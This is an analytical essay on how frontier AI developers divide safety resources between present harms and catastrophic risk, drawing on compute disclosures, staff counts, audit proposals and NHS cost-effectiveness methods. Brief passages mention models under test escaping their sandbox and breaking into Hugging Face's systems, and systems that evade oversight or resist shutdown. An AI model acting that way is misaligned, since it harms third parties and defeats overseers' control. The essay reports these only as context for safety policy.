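# Dividing an AI developer's safety budget between present harms and possible catastrophes

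## What is a safety budget, and what competes for it?

A safety budget is the money, staff time and computing power that a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) uses to prevent harm from its systems. Some of that harm is already happening. People use AI products for fraud and abuse, and the products sometimes fail the people who rely on them. Other harm might come from more powerful systems than today's, and could be far larger. No developer has the resources to do all the safety work its staff can think of, so each has to decide how to divide its budget between present and possible future harms.

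Few companies face this choice on the largest scale. Frontier AI developers train the most capable general-purpose models of their day, and a model is the trained program behind a chatbot or a coding agent. The research group Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI among the top ones. *California SB 53* (2025), a state law, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Roughly five to eight companies fit that description, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*. The threshold became outdated quickly. In December 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drew attention to Anthropic's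 disclosure that its frontier models had mostly used no more than 10^26 operations.

### Money, staff and computing power

A safety budget consists of three resources that are hard to exchange for one another. Computing power, or "compute", is the most expensive. It was Anthropic's largest operating expense in the second quarter of 2026, at $5.6 billion against revenue of $11.6 billion, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Even a company with enough money cannot always buy more compute at short notice. Anthropic calls the market "intensely competitive" and has already signed up for capacity that starts only between 2028 and 2031. An estimate from May 2026 in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* shows demand for model output growing much faster than supply. Staff are scarce in a different way, because their skills are specialized. An investigator who tracks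 child abuse networks and a researcher who studies the internal workings of neural networks cannot do each other's jobs.

A company can use the same chips for almost any job, so safety work competes with other uses before anyone divides the safety budget. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models how a developer divides its chips, assuming that it starts with 45 per cent serving paying customers, 50 per cent on research into stronger models, and 5 per cent on safety research. Extra safety compute must come from one of the other two uses. Taking it from customers reduces their service now. Taking it from capability research delays both better models and the day when the research chips become free to serve customers. Which loss is smaller depends mostly on how much customers would gain from those chips. Gan asks where the compute for a larger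 safety budget should come from; how to split that budget between kinds of harm is a separate problem.

A safety budget that pays for enough researchers can still fall short if it doesn't provide enough chips, because researchers and chips need each other. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which progress in AI software is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. The formula describes AI research in general, so its exponents shouldn't be relied on for safety work in particular, but it can illustrate the problem. In an invented example, a safety department of 100 researchers hires 100 more and gets no extra chips. Its output rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so the second hundred researchers add less than half of what the first hundred produced. To double its output, the department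 would have needed twice the chips as well.

A developer can also be short of reviewers rather than chips. Anthropic uses automated monitors to check what its AI agents have done. The monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of those go to a human reviewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's disclosures. More chips for the monitors would increase the number of flagged transcripts, but not the number that people read unless there were also more reviewers.

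For the same reason, the share of one resource that goes to safety is a poor measure of the whole safety budget. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 per cent of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. But the company also cautioned, as IT之家 reported, that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training does.

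People can also disagree about what belongs in a safety budget. For example, training a model to follow instructions faithfully makes it safer, but also helps it sell. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to define capability work so that a rule could limit it. They concluded that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect classification, and chose to err towards counting doubtful work as capability. A company that publishes its safety spending has a reason to count doubtful work as safety instead.

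### The claimants

The most widely backed survey of the harms is Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated advisers. The report sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic effects such as lost jobs. Those categories suit a survey of evidence, but a developer dividing a budget needs slightly different ones that more closely match the teams that do the work.

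Everyday misuse and product harm include fraud, sexual abuse imagery and conversations about self-harm. According to the summary in ASIS International's *2026 International Safety Report*, fraudsters are making growing use of deepfakes, which are fabricated images, audio or video of real people, and many of the tools are free, need no expertise and leave the user anonymous. A typical project in this area is building a classifier, a small model that reads each request and blocks those that seek sexual images of children. Self-harm differs from the other examples because the person in distress is not misusing anything, and any failure lies in how the product responds. All of these are clearly present harms, because AI systems in use today cause or enable them and there are victims to count.

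Severe misuse means large-scale cyberattacks and the making of biological weapons. One defense against cyberattacks is to find software flaws before criminals do. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) states that defenders directed its model Claude to more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software.

This group fits neither "present" nor "future". People already use AI tools to find vulnerabilities and write malicious code, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. In biology, the same summary describes only a potential harm, in that advanced systems can supply detailed technical information that could lower the barriers to an attack. Developers have already added safeguards against this, so the spending is present even where the harm is not. Sorting by size doesn't work any better, because definitions of "catastrophic" differ.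 Under the California law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in one of a few listed ways. A $2 billion cyberattack that a frontier model carried out without human supervision would qualify. It would fall well short of the stronger definition that matters for the long-run side of a safety budget, which is an AI-related event that kills very large numbers of people or permanently removes human control. A developer that splits its budget into "present" and "catastrophic" therefore has to decide where to count its cyber team, and that decision can change the overall split considerably without changing anybody's work.

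Alignment research is work to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, including systems stronger than today's. Much of it is motivated by the fear of losing control of a system that evades oversight, carries out long plans of its own and resists being shut down. Some researchers search records of a model's behaviour for actions that nobody asked for. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 study of this kind, with examples from tests and from the company's internal use. Developers themselves say the problem is unsolved. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gives Anthropic's "uncertainties about alignment" as the reason to avoid letting AI systems improve themselves without human oversight.

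### Why "speculative" is a disputed word

People who want more of the budget for present harms often call loss of control speculative. This can mean that no such catastrophe has happened, which is true and undisputed. It can also mean that there is nothing to observe, so spending on the problem isn't based on evidence, which is disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) make a careful version of the complaint. They argue that technical work is easier to do and assess on systems that exist, and that drawing lessons for future systems requires the further assumption that the findings will carry over.

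Those on the other side reply that early forms of the problem are already on record, such as the unintended actions in Anthropic's study. Bengio and colleagues took a middle position, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. They said that current systems may show early signs of such behaviour but are not yet highly capable of it, and that experts differ widely on how likely the worst scenarios are. Early signs also don't necessarily mean there is much danger today. Anthropic rates the expected harm from the misalignment it knows about as low in its *Risk Report* (2026). So it is fair to call the forecast speculative, but the early signs have been observed, and it is hard to judge how much they should change the forecast.

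### Two definitions of AI safety

What people call "AI safety" affects the division before anyone has compared a single project. Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish a broad definition from a narrow one. On the broad definition, which they call the Safety Conception, research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Bias, fraud and privacy are then as much a part of it as loss of control. On the narrow definition, the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals exclusively or primarily with catastrophic harms from future systems. (They also discuss an Engineering Conception, which restricts the methods instead of the harms and would exclude much theoretical and policy work.)

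Suppose a developer spends $60 million on safeguards against fraud, abuse and self-harm and $40 million on alignment. On the broad definition, its safety budget is $100 million, of which 40 per cent goes to alignment. On the narrow definition, its safety budget is $40 million, all for alignment, and the other $60 million is a cost of running the product. Two companies doing identical work could therefore publish very different safety figures. The narrow definition also shields alignment from competition, because a fraud project is eligible for the money only if it can be shown to bear on future catastrophes.

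Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broad definition. They point out that most technical safety research uses existing models, and that much of it helps with both present harms and possible catastrophes. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training data. They also argue that a field that ranks every project by its expected reduction in harm will prevent more harm than one that rules some projects out in advance. They answer the worry that catastrophic risks would then lose out by saying that work on those risks would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first wherever it had more merit, though they suspect it does not have more merit.

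This is hard to fault as a rule for ranking projects, but it is close to true by construction, because it compares ranking by merit with ranking by merit under a restriction, and the restriction can only hurt. A real company could adopt the broad label and still not rank projects by merit. It may come to favour whichever harm is in the news, and a protected sum for alignment could be a reasonable defence against that. The definition of a safety budget given at the outset is broad because a budget that excludes one of the two kinds of harm doesn't show the choice between them.

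### Units for comparing unlike harms

Ranking by merit needs some common vocabulary, and economists and health planners supply most of it.

| Term | Meaning | Example (figures invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity cost | The benefit lost because a resource did not go to its best other use | An alignment experiment takes a week of chip time that could have trained a better fraud detector; its opportunity cost is the 200 frauds the detector would have stopped |
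| Marginal benefit | The good that the next unit of spending does, as opposed to the average unit | Ten reviewers catch 1,000 abusive accounts a month, or 100 each; an eleventh would catch 20 more |
| Expected value | The sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability | A project with a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 50,000 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 50 lives |
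| QALY (quality-adjusted life year) | A year of life in full health gained | A treatment that gives four more years at half of full health yields two QALYs |
| DALY (disability-adjusted life year) | A year of healthy life lost, to early death or to illness | A death ten years too early costs ten DALYs |

Marginal benefit is the one people most often get wrong. The ten reviewers in the table have an excellent record, at 100 accounts each, but an eleventh would add only 20. Hiring the eleventh is justified only if those 20 accounts are worth more than whatever else the salary would buy.

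### Why health systems are a useful comparison

Health systems have long had to divide limited money, staff and equipment between treating current patients and preparing for epidemics that may not come for decades. They compare harms as different as a broken hip and a novel virus, and their economists, doctors and philosophers have publicly debated the methods for doing so. An AI developer can borrow a lot from them if it allows for three differences.

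A national health service spends public money on behalf of a population that both pays the taxes and falls ill. An AI developer, by contrast, sets its own safety budget out of revenue and investors' money, and many of the people its systems could hurt are neither customers nor shareholders. Some companies have taken on a wider duty. Anthropic explains in its *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its sale of shares to the public, that as a public benefit corporation it must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a stated public purpose. This duty does not specify how much weight to give each.

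Unlike a hospital treating influenza, an AI developer causes some of the harm it tries to reduce. When a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm, the company that built it owes that teenager more than a bystander would, and ranking spending options by QALYs alone leaves out this extra obligation. The developer can also delay or withdraw the product, which reduces revenue and deprives users of it but may not use any of the safety budget.

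AI products also change within months. Claude took the lead in less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in February 2026 and in about 26 per cent by August, according to company figures reported by IT之家. By the time a careful study of how well a safeguard works is out, the company may have replaced the model it describes. Planners can rely on an old estimate of a drug's effect because the drug is the same molecule at the end of a ten-year trial as at the start.

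## How do AI developers divide their safety resources now?

Developers publish very little about how they divide their safety budgets. Anthropic has estimated how much of its research compute goes to safety, OpenAI has given a cost for one monitoring system, and outsiders have counted staff and papers. These figures measure different things and are based on different definitions of safety, so they can't be used to rank the companies.

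### Anthropic's 6 per cent

The most direct figure is still from Anthropic, which used 6 per cent of its research and development (R&D) compute for safety between 13 and 20 July 2026. The company published the figure on 17 September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with measurements of how much of its AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee its AI agents. A few days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading developers to slow down together. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, the company offered the three measurements as a way to follow such a slowdown and described compute as "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

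For that purpose, the worse mistake is to count capability research as safety, and Anthropic defined safety research narrowly. IT之家 reported that the estimate excluded work that advances both capability and safety, as well as a separate pool of compute that runs safety classifiers. The 6 per cent therefore omits a large part of what protects people from today's products, and Anthropic called it conservative. Neither IT之家 nor EconoTimes reported a breakdown of the 6 per cent by kind of harm. Some of it could be research on fraud or self-harm, and some is presumably alignment research.

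The 6 per cent is a share of R&D compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers. If half of the $5.6 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026 went to R&D (an invented share), 6 per cent of that half would be $168 million for the quarter, or 3 per cent of the company's whole compute bill. The figure also covers only one week. If a big training run had doubled R&D compute that week while safety researchers carried on as usual, the share would have dropped to 3 per cent.

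News outlets disagree about what a second figure from the same analysis, about 12 per cent, measures. IT之家 reported that it is safety's share when counting only the R&D that AI systems carry out. EconoTimes reported that it is the share of all R&D compute used for AI-driven R&D, which would not measure safety's share at all. Both outlets agree on the 6 per cent figure, so it is safer to rely on that alone.

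### OpenAI's monitoring cost and Anthropic's accounts

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, appear not to have published a comparable share. OpenAI has published a different kind of figure, on the monitoring system it introduced in August 2026 for its riskiest work. The system adds about 20 per cent to the compute used by the work it covers, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. That percentage applies only to the monitored work, not to all of OpenAI's compute. If the system covered a tenth of the company's computing (again an invented figure), it would add 2 per cent to the total.

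This money is also hard to assign to one side of the budget. OpenAI acted partly because of an incident in July, when models being tested for offensive hacking skills escaped their sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. The break-in was a present harm, but it was also an early, small version of what people worried about loss of control fear. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, a type of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its newest models meant for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. Delays like these can cost a developer more than its monitors do, and they don't appear in any figure for safety compute.

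Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a securities filing for which the company is legally liable, gives a lot of information about compute. It names the company's compute suppliers and the sums committed to each, about $800 billion in all. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter analysis of the filing, calculated that Anthropic spent 48 cents on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, down from $2.51 in the first quarter of 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing closely and listed ten main takeaways in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, none of which covers the size of the safety budget. Mowshowitz also complained that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to bear real costs for safety. US accounting rules require a company to report its total R&D expense, but not to separate safety from the rest.

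### Counting people

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (March 2026) roughly estimated how many people at the leading companies work on safety, and compared the investment in them to a rounding error. According to the summary in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent.

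The average hides large differences between companies. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200 and xAI's at two or three. If Olson's total used the same figures, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had only about 170 between them, which seems low given how much safety research they publish. Differences in what counts as a safety job could explain it. Mentat points out that the count doesn't define the term, although alignment research, red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses), trust and safety, and policy are different kinds of work. Trust-and-safety teams handle abuse on a running product, so whether they are included largely determines whether the count covers present harms. For example, a hypothetical company of 5,000 people with 150 alignment researchers and 250 abuse investigators would have 3 per cent of its workforce in safety if only the researchers counted,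 and 8 per cent if both groups did.

Olson's column opens with three present harms: errors, poor testing in real use and harm to mental health. The 3.4 per cent can show neglect of those problems in particular only if the count included the people who work on them, though a reader could easily take it that way after such an opening.

Headcounts and compute shares can also move in opposite directions. Alignment experiments on large models need many chips per researcher, while abuse investigations depend more on staff than on chips. A developer that moved money from alignment experiments to abuse investigations could report more safety staff and less safety compute in the same year.

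### Counting papers

Anyone can collect published research and repeat the count, which is an advantage over the other evidence. The largest study relevant to the split is *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Ilan Strauss and colleagues. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published from January 2020 to March 2025 and identified 1,178 as being about safety and reliability. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities.

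Strauss and colleagues found that corporate research increasingly focused on work done before release, namely alignment and model testing, while attention to problems that arise in use, such as bias, had declined. They found large gaps in research on medical and financial uses, misinformation, hallucinations, and persuasive or addictive features. They recommended giving outside researchers more access to data on how people use deployed systems, because companies hold most of it.

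This is some evidence that present harms get a shrinking share of published safety research. But the division between pre-deployment and deployment research doesn't match the one between future and present harms. Training a model before release to refuse requests for sexual images of children addresses a present harm, and watching how deployed agents behave can provide evidence about loss of control. Much work on present harms also never becomes a paper. An engineer who retrains a fraud classifier every week has no reason to write one, and describing the classifier in detail would help fraudsters evade it.

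*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a smaller study by Finke, estimated the share of each company's output that concerns safety. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, used a language model to estimate from each title the probability that the work concerned safety, and fitted a trend for each company. The safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind, and falling clearly at Anthropic, which surprised Finke.

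Readers of the study offered good reasons to doubt the comparison. Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate alignment site that Finke's program seems to have missed. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to language models, which lowers its safety share. The most serious objection is that frontier developers rarely publish research that would help competitors build better models. As an invented example, suppose a developer completes 100 safety projects and 400 capability projects, and publishes 60 of the safety projects and 20 of the capability projects. Safety would make up 75 per cent of its publications but 20 per cent of its projects. Finke called the link between publications and the real quantity of interest dubious, and agreed that a better version would weight papers by the effort behind them, though this would still leave out unpublished work.

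### Shares that people have promised or proposed

OpenAI made the best-known promise in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the problem 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over the next four years. The announcement said this work would be in addition to existing work on current models, misuse, bias and overreliance, so the 20 per cent was for one kind of future risk and not for safety as a whole.

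The promise covered only compute "secured to date", so the team's share could shrink as the company acquired more. For example, a company with 100,000 chips might set aside 20,000 of them. If it had 500,000 chips two years later, it could still keep its promise while giving the team only 4 per cent of its compute.

OpenAI does not seem to have kept even the narrower promise. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI then dissolved the team and spread its work across other groups. Later that month Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, from anonymous sources, that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team's allocation never came close to 20 per cent. The team had not learned how to calculate the figure, which could have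 meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or a small amount at first and most of it at the end. Outsiders could not check, because OpenAI published neither the total nor what the team received.

Yoshua Bengio and 24 co-authors made a broader proposal in the journal Science in the same month. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, they called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6 per cent looks like less than a fifth of that minimum, but the two figures are not directly comparable. A budget includes salaries, safety research needs less compute than frontier training does, and "ethical use" would include work that Anthropic's narrow definition leaves out. Even so, these differences would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

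The one-third figure also says nothing about how to divide the money within safety. A developer could meet it with fraud prevention alone or with alignment alone. Nor did Bengio and co-authors derive it from an estimate of what each extra dollar would achieve; it expresses a judgement that safety deserves effort on a scale comparable to capability work. (Some would rather have a share that rises as models become more capable.)

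### How a verified disclosure would work

The failure of the 20 per cent pledge shows why a stated share needs a definition and somebody to check it. In November 2026 three members of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed a system that would provide both. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argued for regular, externally audited reports on how companies use their compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, then set out a procedure. It is mainly meant to slow capability research in a way that competitors can trust, but the reports would also include information about safety.

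The company first logs all its computing jobs in a database, with the chip-hours and type of chip for each. For a research job, it also records the owner, code and datasets, and links to any other jobs or agents that the job started. For a monitoring job, it adds a link to the work that the job monitors.

To classify the jobs, the company next converts hours on different chips into a common unit, estimates how much capacity sat idle, and sorts the rest using both AI and human judgement. Dean and Larsen count any computing that improves capabilities as "capabilities", even if it also improves safety. "Safeguard classifiers" are monitors that check for misuse, and "non-capabilities R&D" is research with minimal effect on capabilities.

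The company then discloses the totals, its method and its estimated error rate, perhaps every two weeks. Dean and Larsen would put the first disclosures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later ones in financial reports or another channel with real liability for false statements.

Finally, an outside auditor checks the disclosure. In Lifland's account, the auditor has to verify both that the computing they can see follows the claimed allocation and that the company isn't doing other work on computing they can't see. A company could pass the first check and still run a secret training job in somebody else's data centre.

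Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with the figures in the first column below. The second column shows the same company after it has moved compute away from capability research. It comes from the version of the proposal on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026), *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. All the numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real developer.

| Use of compute (illustrative) | Before reallocation | After reallocation |
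|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, not used for training | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, then used for training | 2% | about 1% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In the first column, non-capabilities research gets 4 of the 68 points for R&D, or 5.9 per cent. Anthropic's share is almost exactly the same, so the example is plausible, but its figures are still hypothetical.

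### How relabelling changes the share

Classification is the weakest part of this procedure. Westover and Sheffield, who proposed detailed rules for it, wanted a definition of capability work that companies could not evade by reframing their activities. They observed that the most robust rule would classify everything an AI company does as capability work, but they rejected it partly because it would remove the allowance for safety research. If disputes proved too hard to settle, they would consider dropping the exemption for narrow safety work. A disclosure on those terms would contain no separate figure for safety research.

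The share of compute that goes to safety depends heavily on the counting rule. Suppose a hypothetical developer uses 2,000 units of compute. R&D takes 1,000: 60 for research that only improves safety, 100 for research that improves both safety and capability, and 840 for pure capability research. Another 40 units run safeguard classifiers, and the remaining 960 serve customers.

| What the developer counts as safety | Safety compute | Out of | Reported share |
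|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-only research, as a share of all compute | 60 | 2,000 | 3% |
| Safety-only research, as a share of R&D | 60 | 1,000 | 6% |
| Safety-only research and classifiers, as a share of R&D and classifiers | 100 | 1,040 | 9.6% |
| The same, plus research with both effects | 200 | 1,040 | 19.2% |

The developer could truthfully report a safety share anywhere from 3 to 19 per cent, as long as it stated its rule. If it switched from the second rule to the fourth from one year to the next, it could announce that its safety share had tripled without reallocating any chips.

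Audits are better at catching outright mislabelling than at settling honest disagreements. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of, for example, 30 non-capability projects, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If 10 per cent of the compute labelled non-capability was actually used for capability research, the chance of drawing at least one mislabelled project would be 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96 per cent. If only 2 per cent was, the chance would be about 45 per cent. Both calculations assume that a reader could recognize a mislabelled project from its description, which would often be difficult for research that advances both safety and capabilities.

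Dean and Larsen consider the basic procedure too weak to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat. They think stricter auditing could hold the error to about 6 per cent, which would be accurate enough to tell whether capability research takes 64 or 19 per cent of compute. But if the 6 per cent refers to all compute, the error is larger than either safety category in their first example, so a system built to measure the largest use of compute may not measure the smallest ones well.

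### Does any developer publish a present-versus-future split?

No frontier developer appears to publish how it divides its safety budget between present harms and catastrophic risk. OpenAI came closest in 2023, when it gave a figure for work to control future systems, but it gave none for work on current products and did not report what it spent on either. Anthropic's 6 per cent is a single total for all narrow safety research. Theoretical work also tends to use a single total, as Gan does in modelling how a developer allocates compute.

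The two 4 per cent categories in Dean and Larsen's example, safeguard classifiers and non-capabilities research, are not a sound substitute for figures on present and future harms. The classifiers screen for help with biological weapons as well as for fraud. Non-capabilities research can include studies of how chatbots affect people in distress. It can also include minor product development that has nothing to do with safety, because the category requires only that the work has little effect on capabilities.

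A developer that kept the proposed log could measure its actual split with fairly little extra work. Each monitoring job would already be linked to the work it monitors, and each research job would have an owner who knows what the research is for. The company would need to label each job as mainly addressing present harms, mainly addressing possible catastrophes, or addressing both. It would have to do something similar for staff time, because a measure based on compute alone would barely count the people who investigate abuse.

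## How does cost-effectiveness analysis set priorities, and can a lab use it?

A developer that knew exactly how it splits its safety budget would still need a way to judge the split. Health systems often judge their own spending with cost-effectiveness analysis, which compares the extra cost of a treatment with the extra health it brings. England applies the method openly, and economists have checked whether the resulting decisions made the population healthier.

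### The ratio and the threshold

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises England's National Health Service (NHS) on which new medicines are worth their price. It compares each medicine with usual care and divides the difference in cost by the difference in QALYs. In an invented example, usual care costs £10,000 and gives a patient four QALYs, while a new drug costs £34,000 and gives five. The cost-effectiveness ratio is £24,000 per QALY. Dividing £34,000 by five would give only £6,800, but that would credit the drug with four QALYs the patient would have had without it.

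The ratio then has to fall below a threshold. In April 2026 NICE raised its standard range from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY. It expects the increase to add three to five medicines a year to the roughly 70 it already recommends. For ultra-rare diseases, the threshold can be as high as £300,000 per QALY.

The threshold ought to depend on what the money would otherwise achieve. When NICE recommends a medicine that costs more than the usual care, the NHS has to cut or delay other services to pay for it, and other patients lose health. If those services produce a QALY for every £15,000, then spending £24,000 to gain one QALY means other patients lose 1.6 QALYs. NICE would reject that drug at a threshold of £15,000 but recommend it at £30,000, which would leave the population less healthy.

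NICE accepts this principle but has never based its threshold range on it. *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* (Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original figures came from judgement in NICE's early years, when nobody had measured what extra NHS spending achieves. The 2026 increase came out of trade talks with the United States, after threats of trade measures and warnings from drug companies that they would invest elsewhere. *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, published by the Office of Health Economics, a research organization that has received funding from the drug industry's trade association, was more favourable. It argued that elected ministers should perhaps set the threshold, since it can also serve aims such as innovation and economic growth, but it too asked what evidence supported the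 new numbers. Ministers may reasonably decide to spend health money to attract investment, but the threshold then no longer tests which medicines make the population healthier.

### What the health service gains per pound

*Methods for the estimation of the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold* (Claxton, Martin and colleagues, 2015) is the best-known attempt to measure what NHS money achieves at the margin. At the time, 152 local bodies spent most of the NHS budget, and some had more money than others. Claxton and colleagues estimated how differences in their spending affected death rates in 11 areas of disease, then converted the deaths into years of life lost and adjusted those years for quality of life. For 12 other areas, such as mental health, they had no usable estimate of the effect on deaths, so they assumed that spending reduced the burden of disease by the same proportion as in the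 first 11. Their central estimate was £12,936 per QALY, based on spending in 2008.

They applied it to ranibizumab, a drug for an eye disease caused by diabetes. At its original price, the drug would have cost the NHS up to £80 million a year. Spending that money on the drug would have displaced other care, and other patients would have lost about 6,184 QALYs, partly through 411 extra deaths. Most of those deaths would have been from cancer and from heart, lung and digestive diseases, among patients who had no part in the decision.

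Claxton and colleagues estimated an 89 per cent probability that the true figure was below £20,000. That probability doesn't account for doubts about the method itself, and OHE (2015) objected that they had to make many strong assumptions because data were scarce. The objection has some merit, because half of any change in spending went to the 12 areas without a measured effect on deaths. But the assumptions could have made the estimate too high or too low, and Claxton and colleagues thought it was more likely too high, partly because it left out the later benefits of preventing disease.

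They also tested for diminishing returns. Local bodies with less money than the government's formula recommended got more health from each extra pound than those with more. Paying for a costly new drug therefore loses more health elsewhere per pound than paying for a cheap one, because the NHS has to cut more valuable care.

### Did NICE's recommendations improve health?

In a 2024 Lancet study, *Population-health impact of new drugs*, Naci, Murphy and colleagues added up the effect of two decades of NICE decisions. They collected 339 favourable appraisals of 183 new drugs from 2000 to 2020, and took the extra cost and extra QALYs per patient from each. They estimated the number of patients from sales volumes and typical lengths of treatment. They assumed that the NHS could have produced a QALY for every £15,000 spent on its existing services, the figure the UK health department uses.

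About 19.8 million patients received the drugs and gained 3.75 million QALYs, at an extra cost of £75.1 billion. The same money could have produced 5 million QALYs in other services, so the population lost about 1.25 million. The median extra cost per QALY gained was £6,478 for drugs against infections and £30,000 for cancer drugs, which accounted for a net loss of 0.87 million QALYs.

The overall result depends heavily on the assumption that the NHS could produce a QALY elsewhere for £15,000. The drugs cost £75.1 billion and produced 3.75 million QALYs, or about £20,000 per QALY, so they did net harm only if the NHS could produce QALYs elsewhere for less than that. If QALYs elsewhere cost £30,000 each, the drugs produced a net gain of 1.25 million QALYs. The evidence favours a figure below £20,000, but nobody observed the 5 million QALYs that patients supposedly missed.

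The study had other weaknesses. NICE had blacked out some of the data, so Naci and colleagues filled gaps from other sources. Their totals also stop in 2020, before most of the drugs had cheap generic versions. The total stayed negative when they cut the price of drugs that already had generics by 90 per cent, but that doesn't settle how the newer drugs will do over their whole lifetimes. On the other hand, many of NICE's estimates assume that cancer drugs extend life before trials have shown it, and the study left out the £1.3 billion that England spent through a separate Cancer Drugs Fund.

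People arguing about the 2026 increase have often counted only the gains or only the losses. The industry's trade association estimated that 15,000 patients a year could benefit (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). Those gains have to be weighed against losses elsewhere. An analysis in The BMJ estimated that the whole trade deal would divert about £45 billion from other NHS care by 2036 and could cause 229,000 deaths (summarized by BMJ Group, 2026). A reply, *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?*, objected that the analysis left out the health the medicines would bring. It also applied the same method to recent pay rises for hospital doctors and got 110,000 to 130,000 deaths.

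The reply treats that second number as a sign that the method is unreliable, but it could equally be a sign that pay rises also have large opportunity costs. Either way, it is unfair to test one kind of spending and exempt the rest, and an AI developer could easily do this. Its staff can count the accounts that a fraud filter blocks, so they may test the filter strictly but exempt work that is harder to measure, or cut that work's funding because they have no number for it.

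### Why the last dollar should do equal good everywhere

The threshold is one part of a general rule for dividing a fixed budget. Suppose a developer has B dollars for two uses and spends x on the first. If H₁ and H₂ are the amounts of harm that each use prevents, the total is

H₁(x) + H₂(B − x).

Moving one more dollar to the first use adds its marginal benefit there, H₁′(x), and loses the marginal benefit in the second, H₂′(B − x). The move is worthwhile as long as the first is larger. With diminishing returns, each transfer lowers the marginal benefit in the use that gains money and raises it in the other. The total is highest when the two are equal:

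H₁′(x) = H₂′(B − x).

The same condition applies to every pair of uses in a longer list. If the last dollar spent on each use prevents 0.00004 DALYs, the threshold for the whole budget is 1 ÷ 0.00004, or $25,000 per DALY. Any new project that prevents a DALY for less should receive money from the existing ones.

The NHS probably doesn't meet this condition. Bangor University (2026) cites research from York University estimating that £3 billion spent on preventing disease could generate 618,000 QALYs (roughly £4,900 each), about three times as many as the same sum spent on treatment. If the estimate is right, moving money from treatment to prevention would improve health until the best opportunities for prevention ran out.

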